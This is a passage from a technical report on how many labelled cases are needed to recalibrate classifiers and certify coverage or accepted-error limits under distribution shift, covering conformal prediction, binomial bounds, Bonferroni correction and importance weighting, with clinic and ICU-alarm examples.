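√[ k(n + 1 − k) ÷ ((n + 1)²(n + 2)) ]

Neither formula depends on the classifier, so coverage varies by the same amount for a good classifier and a poor one. The table gives the results for a 90% target, along with the standard deviations that Vangala and Navya measured in their study of African languages.

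| Calibration cases | Rank k | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Measured standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 90.5% | 0.063 | 0.06 | 18% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 0.030 | 0.03 | 5.5% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 0.021 | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.009 | Not tested | Below 0.1% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a simpler expression for the variance, α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the accepted miss rate. Halving the standard deviation therefore takes about four times as many labels. If scores tie, coverage tends to be higher than the Beta distribution predicts.

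Vangala and Navya drew 20, 50, 100 or 200 calibration texts per language in each of their 30 random splits. With 20 texts, average coverage was 90.4%, close to the 90.5% the formula gives. They drew the calibration and test texts at random from the same pool, so this match is expected. It confirms the calculation but doesn't show that 200 labels are enough if next month's texts differ from this month's.

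A finite test set also adds variation to the measured coverage (*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, 2022). With 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases, the expected standard deviation of that coverage is 0.025, compared with 0.021 from calibration alone. A clinic that measures 87% coverage on a small test set therefore can't conclude that its threshold is wrong.

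Small calibration sets also make more work for staff. On news articles, the deferral rate was 17.5% with 20 calibration texts per language and 10.9% with the full calibration half, a difference of about 660 more texts to read per 10,000 articles. Vangala and Navya don't explain the increase, but one likely cause is that the rule defers a text if its prediction set holds several labels or none. A threshold that is too generous leaves more sets with several labels, and one that is too strict leaves more sets empty. When the model is accurate, errors in either direction can therefore add deferrals instead of cancelling out.

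Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough in practice. For 16 languages, that means 1,600 to 3,200 labels. The total is higher if the operator can't choose which languages to sample. If a language makes up 2% of incoming texts, the operator has to label about 5,000 random texts to get 100 in that language.

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for one clinic

The conformal guarantee averages over all calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic has only one. With 100 calibration cases, 45% of possible sets give coverage below 90%. The guarantee still holds because coverage in the other 55% is high enough to keep the average at or above 90%.

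*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) instead lets the user choose a tolerance and a probability, and calculates the smallest calibration set that achieves them. For a 90% target and a 90% probability, a normal approximation to the Beta distribution gives these sizes:

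| Coverage should be within | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points of the target | About 100 |
| 2 points of the target | About 600 |
| 1 point of the target | About 2,400 |

Coverage above the target only adds deferrals, so a clinic may care only about coverage that is too low. It could require that at least 95% of possible calibration sets give a coverage of 90% or more. With 100 cases, it would have to use the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st, which raises the average coverage to 95%. The prediction sets grow, so the radiologists would usually have more scans to read. With 1,000 cases, the same requirement raises the average coverage only to about 91.5%.

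This stricter guarantee needs at least 29 cases. Even the highest of n scores falls below the 90th percentile with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. The ordinary guarantee needs only nine cases for the same 90% target.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in a system that marks possible omissions in medical summaries under a certified error limit. With fewer calibration documents, clinicians had more sentences to review, but the error rate stayed within the limit.

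### Why rare errors need more labels

A conformal threshold is finite only if k is no larger than n. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* notes that this requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α. Limiting the miss rate to 10% therefore requires at least nine cases, 5% requires 19, and 1% requires 99. With 98 cases and a 1% limit, the clinic would have to defer every case.

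Ninety-nine cases are enough for a finite threshold but not a precise one. The threshold is then the highest calibration score, so one unusual scan determines it. The average miss rate is 1%, but its standard deviation is also about 1%. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2% is 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%.

For a rare error, the important quantity is the spread relative to the limit. With a 10% limit and 100 cases, the standard deviation is about 30% of the limit. The clinic needs about 1,100 cases to get the same relative precision with a 1% limit. Most of these cases provide little information about where the threshold should be, because only the highest 1% of scores are near it.

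Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested calibration size at a 1% limit. Their system gives each email a score for how suspicious it looks, and should flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. They calibrated it on legitimate emails only. For a new email with score s, they calculated

p = (1 + number of calibration emails scoring s or higher) ÷ (n + 1)

and flagged the email if p was at most 0.01. With 100 calibration emails, p is 1/101 for an email that scores higher than all of them and 2/101 for an email that scores higher than all but one. Only the first is below 0.01, so the most suspicious legitimate email sets the threshold alone.

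Bista and colleagues drew calibration sets of different sizes from a pool of 2,000 legitimate emails, using scores from a fine-tuned BERT model. The table compares their results with the standard deviation that the Beta distribution gives for freshly collected emails.

| Calibration emails | Legitimate emails flagged | Standard deviation (points) | Expected with fresh emails (points) | Unwanted emails caught |
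|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 98.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.6% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 99.5% |

The average false-alarm rate was below 1% at every calibration set size, but with 100 emails the rate could exceed the limit if the calibration set was unlucky. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having people review every email until an operator has collected that many.

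The variation in the last row is zero because the pool held only 2,000 emails, so every repetition used the same set. It does not mean that 2,000 emails remove all uncertainty. The other rows also understate the variation somewhat, because their calibration sets came from the same pool and overlapped. The shared pool and test set may also explain why the average was 0.6% in every row instead of close to 1%.

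More labels can't fix a score that takes too few values. When Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the probability that an email was phishing, it returned only ten distinct scores. One threshold caught 88.7% of unwanted emails but flagged 1.5% of legitimate ones, which is over the limit. The next threshold up flagged only 0.1% of legitimate emails but caught just 56.4% of unwanted ones. A larger calibration set could not provide a useful threshold between these two, because no emails had scores in between. Averaging three randomized runs gave 105 distinct scores, and the system then caught 73.2% of unwanted emails while flagging 0.5% of legitimate ones.

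Legitimate emails are usually easy to collect. A clinic that wants to miss at most 1% of its pneumonia cases has a harder task, because only scans from patients with pneumonia count towards the 99 it needs. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, the clinic has to label about 990 random scans to find 99 such patients.

### One temperature or many bins

Temperature scaling needs fewer labels than binning because it fits one constant to all n labelled cases, while binning divides them among B bins and estimates a separate accuracy in each.

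Suppose the clinic has 200 labelled scans and the model is right on 90% of them. The standard error of the overall accuracy is about two percentage points. If the clinic sorts the scans into ten equal bins, it has only 20 scans to estimate each bin's accuracy. In a bin where the model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error is nearly seven points. The estimate could easily be off by about that much in either direction, which could put the whole bin on the wrong side of the deferral threshold.

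Fitting even a single temperature requires some wrong answers in the sample. In the clear-and-blurred example, the model was right on 90.3% of high-confidence scans after the shift. If the clinic labels 20 of these scans, there is a 13% chance that the model is right on all of them. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which would raise the model's confidence to 100% on every scan. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Calibration without Ground Truth* that temperature scaling performs poorly with few labels, citing earlier work by Mozafari and colleagues.

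Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, worked out how the number of labels affects binning with two classes. Each of their B bins holds the same number of labelled cases, and a case's new probability is the share of positives in its bin. They define the risk as the average squared gap between this probability and the true probability given the model's original score.

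The risk has two parts. Each bin's average is uncertain because it comes from only n/B cases, which contributes an error of the order of B/n. Every case in a bin also gets the same probability even if the true probabilities differ, which contributes an error of the order of 1/B². If constants and logarithms are left out, the risk is at most

B/n + 1/B²

With 1,000 labels, this gives 0.067 for four bins, 0.020 for ten bins and 0.050 for 50 bins. The best number of bins grows in proportion to n^(1/3), where n is the number of labels, and with that number of bins the risk falls in proportion to n^(−2/3). The result assumes that the true probability never falls as the score rises, and that it doesn't change too sharply within a small share of cases. In simulations, both parts of the risk changed with the numbers of labels and bins at close to the predicted rates.

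A parametric method such as temperature scaling can need fewer labels than binning. Sun and colleagues compare binning with a method that first fits a curve from a chosen family. If the family includes the true relationship between score and probability, the risk falls approximately in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labels. If it doesn't, some error remains however many labels the clinic collects.

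The risk is a squared error, so halving the typical error in a probability means cutting the risk to a quarter, which takes about four times as many labels at the faster rate and about eight times as many with binning. A clinic with few labels may therefore do better with a single temperature, even if the fit is imperfect, and switch to bins once it has enough labels to see where the temperature is wrong.

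### Reusing the source calibration

A clinic that already has many labelled source scans may not need to relearn the whole correction. Sun and colleagues proved this for label shift, the kind of shift in the first section's pneumonia outbreak.

Their method has two stages. The clinic first bins its source data to turn the model's score into a calibrated source probability z. It then uses the target labels only to estimate how common the disease is in the new population. Let w₁ be the share of ill patients in the target divided by their share in the source, and w₀ the same ratio for healthy patients. The corrected probability is

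w₁z ÷ (w₁z + w₀(1 − z))

In that outbreak, the share of ill patients rose from 10% to 25%, so w₁ is 2.5 and w₀ is 0.83. A scan with a source probability of 50% then has a target probability of 75%, as before.

The target sample is needed only to estimate the share of ill patients, so its contribution to the risk falls in proportion to 1/n. To reduce the risk to ε, the clinic needs on the order of ε^(−1) target labels, compared with ε^(−3/2) if it bins the target data from scratch. Ignoring constants, a risk of 0.01 requires 100 labels instead of 1,000. The constants can be large, especially if one class is rare, so the comparison shows how the requirement grows and not how many labels a particular clinic should collect. The clinic also needs enough source labels to make the first stage accurate.

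Sun and colleagues simulated a shift from 50% positive cases to 10%, with 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels. They averaged the results over ten runs:

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Source calibration, unchanged | 0.019 |
| New bins fitted to the 100 target labels | 0.051 |
| Source calibration plus correction for the new class frequencies | 0.0034 |

Fitting new bins to the target labels was worse than not recalibrating. With 100 labels, the rule for choosing the number of bins allows only four or five. With five, the top bin holds 20 cases, about half of them positive, so every case in it gets a probability near 50%, even though the original scores separated the two classes well.

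The proof does not cover covariate shift. Under label shift, the class frequencies determine how the source probability has to change, but under covariate shift the right correction depends on which inputs share a score and how their mix has changed. In the clear-and-blurred example, the model became less accurate on high-confidence scans because more of them were blurred. The share of patients with pneumonia might not have changed, in which case the label-shift correction would have left every probability as it was. The smaller label requirement therefore can't be carried over to that clinic.

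### Expert answers for a refitted rejector

If the radiologist's accuracy varies from scan to scan, the clinic has to count her answers as well as the true labels toward the data it needs. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) likewise uses inputs labeled with both an expert's answer and the true answer to teach a model how that expert makes mistakes.

Mozannar and Sontag point out that the rejector only needs to predict whether the expert will be wrong, not which label she will give. They tested a setting in which the expert had labelled only a fraction of the data, using a simulated annotator who was right on 91.0% of cat pictures and 97.8% of horse pictures. Learning to predict errors still takes many cases when the expert rarely makes them. If she is right 95% of the time, 100 answers contain only about five errors to learn from.

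The rejector also has to compare two uncertain accuracies. Suppose that on one kind of scan the model is right 85% of the time and the radiologist 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the standard error of the measured difference is √(0.2175/n). With 100 scans it is 4.7 percentage points, about as large as the true difference. The clinic needs about 350 scans to reduce it to 2.5 points. If the radiologist's advantage were only two points, reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,200 scans, though a wrong choice would also do less harm.

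These numbers apply to each kind of scan that the rejector has to distinguish. With two kinds, the clinic needs about 700 true labels and 700 readings to detect a five-point advantage on both. It needs fewer if the model and the radiologist tend to be wrong on the same scans, because the difference between them then varies less.

The clinic can't recalibrate from its past deferrals alone, because the radiologist read only the scans that the old rule sent to her. To learn how she would do on the scans the model answered, the clinic would have to send her a random sample of those too. It also needs true labels from another source, such as a follow-up test or a panel of doctors, because she would appear to be right every time if her own readings served as the true labels.

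The number of readings needed grows with the number of experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* argues that training a separate model for each expert is impractical, so it gives one shared model a small, fixed number of examples from each expert.

Another way to use fewer expert answers is to avoid training a rejector. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, start from the single-label conformal rule. If a set holds several labels, they send the case to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart. For example, a case whose set contains "cat" and "dog" would go to the expert who confuses cats and dogs least, even if another expert is more accurate overall.

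They compared this with several learned deferral methods on two image datasets. CIFAR10-H contains people's answers for the CIFAR-10 test photographs, and HAM10000 contains images of skin lesions.

| | CIFAR10-H | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert answers needed by the learned methods, per expert | 50,000 | 8,000 |
| Expert answers needed by the conformal method, per expert | 1,500 | 840 |

The conformal method was competitive with the learned methods on CIFAR10-H, and beat all of them on HAM10000 with two of the three image models. On both datasets, it used 700 of its expert answers only to choose the miss rate. The comparison probably overstates how many expert answers a clinic would need for a learned rejector, because the learned methods used the full training and validation sets, and two of them also trained the classifier.

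Bary and colleagues also tried to find how much CIFAR-10 data makes the learned methods preferable, which comes close to measuring how much data a refitted rejector needs. But they tested the methods without a distribution shift. They also had to simulate the experts' answers for the CIFAR-10 training images, and all nine HAM10000 experts were simulated.

A limited search, which may have missed some work, found no study in which a rejector was refitted on increasing numbers of target cases with a human expert's answers. The estimate of 350 scans for each kind of case is a calculation about one comparison, and nobody appears to have tested whether a rejector refitted on that many would defer well.

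## How many labels does a guaranteed error rate need?

A limit on accepted error is harder to guarantee than set coverage. Every labelled case counts towards set coverage, and the Beta calculation in the previous section gives its spread in advance for any classifier. Accepted error is measured only on the cases the model answers, so if the clinic labels 1,000 scans and the model answers 10%, the estimate rests on 100 scans. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes that estimates of accepted error therefore become unstable at low acceptance rates.

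The number of accepted cases also changes with the threshold, and the error rate among them can rise or fall. Suppose a model makes one error in its 20 most confident answers and none in the next 20. Accepting all 40 instead of the first 20 lowers the observed error rate from 5% to 2.5%, so a stricter threshold isn't always safer. Coverage of conformal prediction sets is different, because a looser threshold can only add labels to a set, so coverage can't fall.

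### Testing one threshold

Suppose the clinic fixes a threshold before it sees any target labels. It then labels a random sample of target scans, and the rule accepts m of them. If the true accepted error is p, the probability of at most k errors among those m scans is

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(m, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(m − i)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i scans out of m. The clinic sets p equal to its limit α and calculates this probability. If the result is at most δ, for example 5%, a rule with an error rate of exactly α would rarely make so few errors, and a worse rule would do so even less often. The clinic can then approve the rule with 95% confidence.

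This is the exact binomial test. An equivalent test uses the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the error rate p at which the probability equals δ. The rule passes if this bound is at most α. The confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the true accepted error is above the limit, the clinic would approve the rule on at most 5% of possible samples.

With no errors, the condition is (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so m must be at least ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α). For a 5% limit this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59. The table shows how many accepted cases the clinic needs at 95% confidence.

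| Errors among accepted cases | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These are the smallest samples on which a rule can pass, and a good rule will often fail with so few cases. If the true accepted error is 3%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row is 17%. Even at a true error of 1%, the chance is 55%.

### The margin below the limit

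To plan a sample, the clinic has to guess the rule's true accepted error, r. A normal approximation then gives the number of accepted cases for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence:

m ≈ [(1.645 · √(α(1 − α)) + 0.84 · √(r(1 − r))) ÷ (α − r)]²

The denominator is the margin between the limit and the true error. Because the formula squares it, halving the margin takes about four times as many cases. For a 5% limit:

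| True accepted error | Margin (points) | Accepted cases needed | Labels needed at 70% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | About 250 | About 360 |
| 3% | 2 | About 630 | About 900 |
| 4% | 1 | About 2,740 | About 3,900 |

With 630 accepted cases, the model can make up to 22 errors and still pass, an observed error of 3.5%.

The clinic can widen the margin by deferring more. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the true accepted error from 4% to 2% and the acceptance rate from 70% to 40%. The clinic then needs about 630 labels instead of 3,900, but its radiologists have to read twice as many scans from then on.

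If the threshold is already fixed, the clinic can also save labels by running the rule first and labelling only the scans it accepts. A clinic still choosing between thresholds can't do this, because it needs labels for every scan that any candidate threshold would accept.

### The price of searching

Most clinics will want to compare several thresholds and keep the one that defers the fewest scans, but each threshold they test is another chance for a bad rule to pass by luck. If a clinic tested 20 rules on separate samples and each rule had an accepted error of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one passing would be as high as 64%. Thresholds tested on the same scans tend to pass or fail together, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

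*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes the standard version of the Bonferroni correction. The operator lists K candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration results, tests each at δ/K, and uses the most permissive one that passes. If none passes, the procedure returns no threshold.

For a 5% limit, the correction has this effect:

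| Candidates | Error-free accepted cases needed | Accepted cases for an 80% chance of passing, if the true error is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | About 630 |
| 59 | 138 | About 1,700 |
| 885 | 191 | About 2,400 |

The last column uses the same normal approximation for one particular candidate, and is rougher for the larger grids.

The list of candidates has to include every choice the operator makes after seeing labels. If a clinic's rule fails a test on 250 labels and the clinic tests it again on 500, the clinic has also searched over sample sizes. *ShiftGuard* (2026) accounts for this by counting each combination of scoring method, threshold and calibration size as a separate candidate. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, so it claims no finite-sample guarantee.

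Some methods use the calibration scores as candidate thresholds, so the case whose score sets the threshold is not a random draw from the accepted cases. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves that the exact bound still holds if the test counts only the cases that score higher than that one.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated choosing a threshold without a valid bound. Using 200 calibration cases, they chose the most permissive threshold whose observed error among accepted cases was at most 5%. In testing, the error exceeded that limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. The exact test with a Bonferroni correction never exceeded the limit in these simulations, but it accepted almost nothing at 5%. At a 10% limit, in the easiest setting, it accepted 54.5% of cases, compared with 98.2% for the uncorrected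 rule.

The number of labels needed also depends on the bound. Zhou and Wang treated all 200 scores as candidate thresholds and used 90% confidence, so the exact test needs 73 error-free accepted cases for a 10% limit and 149 for a 5% limit. Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound that also works for losses other than right or wrong, needs 380 and 1,520, so with 200 labels it would reject even a perfect detector.

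### Two ways to avoid the correction

If an operator tests thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full δ. But the first test usually covers only the few most confident cases, where the sample is too small to pass or a single error causes failure. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found this method brittle for that reason and tested the whole grid with a Bonferroni correction instead.

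The other way is to split the labels, choose a threshold on one part, and test only that threshold on the other at the full δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for both this procedure and the corrected grid. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) also splits the labels, and needs 22 error-free cases in the second part for a 10% limit at 90% confidence.

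In the clinic's example, an even split would take about 1,260 accepted cases, 630 in each half, compared with about 1,700 for a corrected search over 59 thresholds. This assumes that the clinic uses the first half to pick a threshold with a true error of 3%. If it picks one with a true error of 4%, the test on the second half will probably reject that threshold.

### A test on intensive-care alarms

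Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured the penalty for searching, using 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, from monitors in three US hospitals. Experts had judged 71% of the alarms false.

Their system can keep an alarm, suppress it, or defer it for review. The guarantee limits the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine, so the suppressed alarms correspond to the accepted cases. There is no guarantee for decisions to keep an alarm.

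The system suppresses an alarm if the model's probability that the alarm is genuine is below one threshold and a score for the reliability of the signals is above another. Syed and Yasaei tried 59 probability thresholds and 15 reliability thresholds, for 885 combinations. They also tested the 59 probability thresholds alone. Their main experiment had 15 runs, with three training seeds for each of five data splits.

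With about 1,555 calibration alarms per run and a 5% limit, they compared three ways to choose among the 59 thresholds:

| How they chose the threshold | Runs with an approved threshold | Approved runs over the limit on test alarms | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error at most 5% | 15 | 10 | 82.8% |
| Exact bound without correction | 14 | 3 | 71.7% |
| Exact bound with Bonferroni correction | 14 | 0 | 57.3% |

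The last column averages over all 15 runs and counts a run without an approved threshold as zero. The model was the same in every row, so the fall from 82.8% to 57.3% is due to the guarantee.

Syed and Yasaei then made the test stricter by selecting a rule on one half of the calibration alarms and testing it on the other half.

| Candidates | Runs certified at a 5% limit, out of 15 | False alarms suppressed |
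|---|---|---|
| 3 probability thresholds | 1 | 4.9% |
| 30 probability thresholds | 7 | 21.4% |
| 59 probability thresholds | 6 | 19.9% |
| 885 combinations | 1 | 3.9% |
| Grid chosen on the first half | 8 | 28.7% |

The smallest grid probably failed because it contained no good threshold, and the largest because the correction was too severe. For the last row, the researchers used the first half to pick, from many grids, the one that allowed the most suppression. They devised this method after seeing the large grid do badly, and it beat the best fixed grid by only one run, so the result is better evidence against very large grids than for this method.

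The penalty for a large grid seems to come from the correction the system still applies when it selects a rule on the first half. The final test of a single rule on fresh alarms is valid without that correction, so making the selection step less strict might increase the number of certified runs.

Testing thresholds in a fixed order did not help. In 15 of 18 runs, the strictest threshold suppressed no alarms, so the upper bound on the error was 100% and a search starting there would stop immediately.

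### Too little data or too weak a model?

Syed and Yasaei also projected how many calibration alarms they would need for every run to pass, both in the main experiment and in a separate one that used the dataset's official training and test sets.

| Limit | Main experiment, 885 candidates | Main experiment, 59 candidates | Official split, 885 candidates | Official split, 59 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
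| 10% | 800 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 500 |
| 2% | Over 8,000 | Over 8,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | Over 8,000 | Never | Over 8,000 | Over 8,000 |

These numbers count all labelled alarms, including those the system keeps or defers. At a 5% limit with 59 candidates, the main experiment needs four times as many labelled alarms as the official split. This is consistent with its smaller margin below the limit, since about 3% of suppressed alarms were genuine in its approved runs, compared with 0.8% on the official split. The projections assume that future scores will look like the observed ones, so a sample of the stated size may still not pass.

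The researchers call a failure sample-limited if the observed error meets the limit but the upper bound does not. More labels may be enough to fix this. They call a failure model-limited if the observed error already exceeds the limit, as in the one cell marked "never". The operator then needs a better model or a better score, because more labels would only confirm that the error is too high. Most failures in the study looked sample-limited.

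A clinic could use the same distinction to decide whether to pay for more labels or retrain its classifier. With a small sample, though, the observed error may be on the wrong side of the limit by chance.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit applies to the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine, but a doctor may care more about how many genuine alarms the system suppresses. In the main experiment, the 885-candidate rules suppressed 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms (2.4%) under the 5% limit and 690 (16%) under the 10% limit. Yet only 6.8% of the alarms suppressed under the 10% limit were genuine. These counts pool repeated runs on the same data. An operator who wants to limit missed emergencies has to directly test the share of genuine alarms that are suppressed.

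The guarantee is also an average over all suppressed alarms. About 6% of alarms lacked a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. Under the 5% limit, with the 59 probability thresholds, 7.5% of the suppressed alarms in this group were genuine (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) when all signals were present.

Dependence between cases weakens the guarantee further. The exact test assumes independent errors, but the 5,037 alarms came from 2,260 recordings, and alarms from one recording share a patient and a device. If alarms came in pairs that were always both right or both wrong, 59 error-free alarms would amount to only 30 independent observations. A rule with a true error rate of 5% would then pass the test 21% of the time instead of 5%.

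Syed and Yasaei checked for this by resampling whole recordings, and no approval changed. They acknowledge that the check is limited, because if none of the suppressed alarms in a sample is genuine, resampling always gives an error of zero, however few alarms there are. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so different recordings may come from the same patient.

The calibration and test alarms came from the same dataset, so the study doesn't test natural distribution shift, although the researchers did add artificial faults to the signals in half the recordings.

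Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases with different error rates and scores, then calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. With a 10% limit, the exact test's rules exceeded the limit in 27% of trials, although the procedure allowed for this in at most 10% of trials. When they mixed all six groups at random, the rules never exceeded the limit. This simulation changes more than the mix of inputs, so it goes beyond covariate shift.

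They found the same pattern in a detector of AI-generated images. Whether a trial exceeded the 20% limit depended on which image generators were missing from the calibration data. Every trial exceeded it when the test included all three of the hardest generators, and none did when the test included at most one of them.

Using the strictest threshold from any calibration group cut the simulated failures at the 10% limit from 27% to 1%, but it also cut the acceptance rate from 62% to 2%. A clinic that recalibrates on a random sample of its own current cases avoids this problem until its patients change again.

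### Guaranteeing the acceptance rate too

A rule can meet any error limit by deferring nearly everything, so an operator may also want a guaranteed minimum acceptance rate. For one fixed threshold, this requires few extra labels. The clinic can allow a 2.5% chance of failure for each guarantee, which raises the minimum number of error-free cases at a 5% error limit from 59 to 72. If the rule accepts 630 of 900 scans, the clinic can be 97.5% confident that the acceptance rate is at least about 67%. A larger unlabelled sample would tighten this bound.

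Newer methods extend such joint guarantees to a search over thresholds and to losses other than right or wrong. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, simultaneously bound the accepted error, the acceptance rate and the value of using the system. The accepted error is a ratio whose denominator, the number of accepted cases, varies with the sample, so they bound an average score instead. With a 5% limit, each deferred case scores 0, each accepted right answer −0.05 and each accepted wrong answer +0.95. If the average score over all target cases is at most zero, the accepted error is at most 5%. Their bound on this average is tighter when the scores vary little.

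Part of their theory requires at least

32 · ln(32K/δ) ÷ π

labelled cases, where K is the number of candidates and π is the minimum acceptance rate. For 15 candidates, 90% confidence and a 10% minimum, this is about 2,700 cases. For 35 candidates, 95% confidence and a 1% minimum, it is about 32,000. The proof that an approved rule meets both limits doesn't use this condition. It is needed to show that the procedure will approve a rule that is comfortably within the limits.

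In an image segmentation test, the loss was the share of pixels the model mislabelled. With 4,000 labelled images and a 10% limit on the loss, Yu and Liu could typically certify a rule that accepted 22% of images, while a method based on Hoeffding's inequality could not certify accepting any. On another dataset, with 1,500 images and a loss of 0 or 1, the Hoeffding method did better by 4 to 11 percentage points. Yu and Liu's bound therefore helps most when there are many labels and the errors are small and partial. For answers that are either right or wrong, the exact binomial test is already available.

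*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) guarantees an acceptance rate and a limit on risk for prediction sets. One threshold determines which cases to accept, and another controls the size of their prediction sets. The method can reduce misses by adding labels to the sets, which a system that must give a single answer can't do.

Xu and colleagues offer two versions of their method. The first recalculates its thresholds for each new case and meets both limits on average. The second sets its thresholds once and limits the risk with a chosen confidence. The two performed almost identically on CIFAR-10, but with about 10,000 calibration images. The second version is harder to use with small samples. For a 5% risk limit, 70% acceptance and 95% confidence, its formula requires nearly 2,000 labels, even if it considers only one pair of thresholds and the prediction sets always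 contain the correct label. The researchers also describe a search for smaller sets, but their main theorem doesn't cover its result.

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, avoid the correction for a grid by deciding separately whether to trust the model on each new case. Their method can limit either the average risk per accepted case in a batch or the total risk across the batch. Both limits hold only on average over possible calibration sets, like the ordinary conformal guarantee.

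The limit per accepted case also counts a batch with no accepted cases as having zero risk. A system that accepted nothing in half its batches and had a 10% error rate in the others would meet a 5% limit. An operator using this method would therefore need to check separately how often the system answers and how often it is wrong when it does.

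## Can unlabelled target data replace labels?

A clinic that can't afford hundreds of new labels may still have thousands of unlabelled scans from its new patients. These scans show how the mix of inputs has changed, but not how often the model is wrong. To learn about errors, the clinic has to reuse its labelled source data and assume something about how the source and target are related.

### Importance weighting

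Under covariate shift, the model is as likely to be wrong on a given scan as it was before. The source labels are therefore still valid, but the source contains each kind of scan in the wrong proportion. Importance weighting corrects the proportions in three steps:

1. Estimate each input's importance weight, which is its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source.
2. Count each labelled source case as many times as its weight.
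3. Set the threshold so that this weighted sample meets the error limit.

In the clear-and-blurred example, clear scans fell from 90% to 50% of the total. Each clear scan therefore gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each blurred scan gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The table applies these weights to 10,000 labelled source scans.

| | Source count | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scans answered | 7,200 | 0.56 | 4,000 |
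| Blurred scans answered | 600 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Wrong answers on clear scans | 144 | 0.56 | 80 |
| Wrong answers on blurred scans | 120 | 5 | 600 |

The unweighted error rate on accepted cases is 264/7,800, or 3.4%. The weighted rate is 680/7,000, or 9.7%, which is the true rate on the target. The clinic can repeat this calculation for each candidate threshold and keep the most permissive one that meets its error limit.

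Real inputs rarely fall into just two groups, so analysts often estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the training set has equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a scan probability p of coming from the target, the scan's weight is p/(1 − p). With 1,000 scans from each distribution, 100 blurred scans come from the source and 500 from the target, so a blurred scan has p = 5/6 and a weight of 5, as before.

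### Effective sample size

Weighted labels contain less information than the same number of labels from the target. The effective sample size estimates how many target labels they are worth:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of labels. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 source labels, 900 for clear scans and 100 for blurred ones. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. The drop is large because the 100 blurred scans carry half the total weight. If blurred scans had made up 1% of the source, the effective sample size would have been only about 40.

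The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the weights. In this example the model is wrong far more often on the heavily weighted blurred scans, so the estimate of accepted error is only about as precise as one from 235 random target labels, not 360.

A cleverer way of setting the threshold can't avoid this kind of loss in general. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proved a lower bound for every method that uses n labelled source cases to set one threshold on a score. Even with known weights, and provided n is large enough, there are score distributions on which the method's set coverage will often miss its target by an amount of the order of

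√(K²α(1 − α) ÷ n)

Here α is the accepted miss rate and K² is the average squared weight over the source, which is 2.78 in the example. Without a shift, K² is 1, so the shift has the same effect on this bound as reducing n from 1,000 to 360.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies importance weights to the conformal threshold. Ordinary split conformal prediction counts every calibration score equally. The weighted version gives the score of calibration case i a share of

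w_i ÷ (w_1 + … + w_n + w_new)

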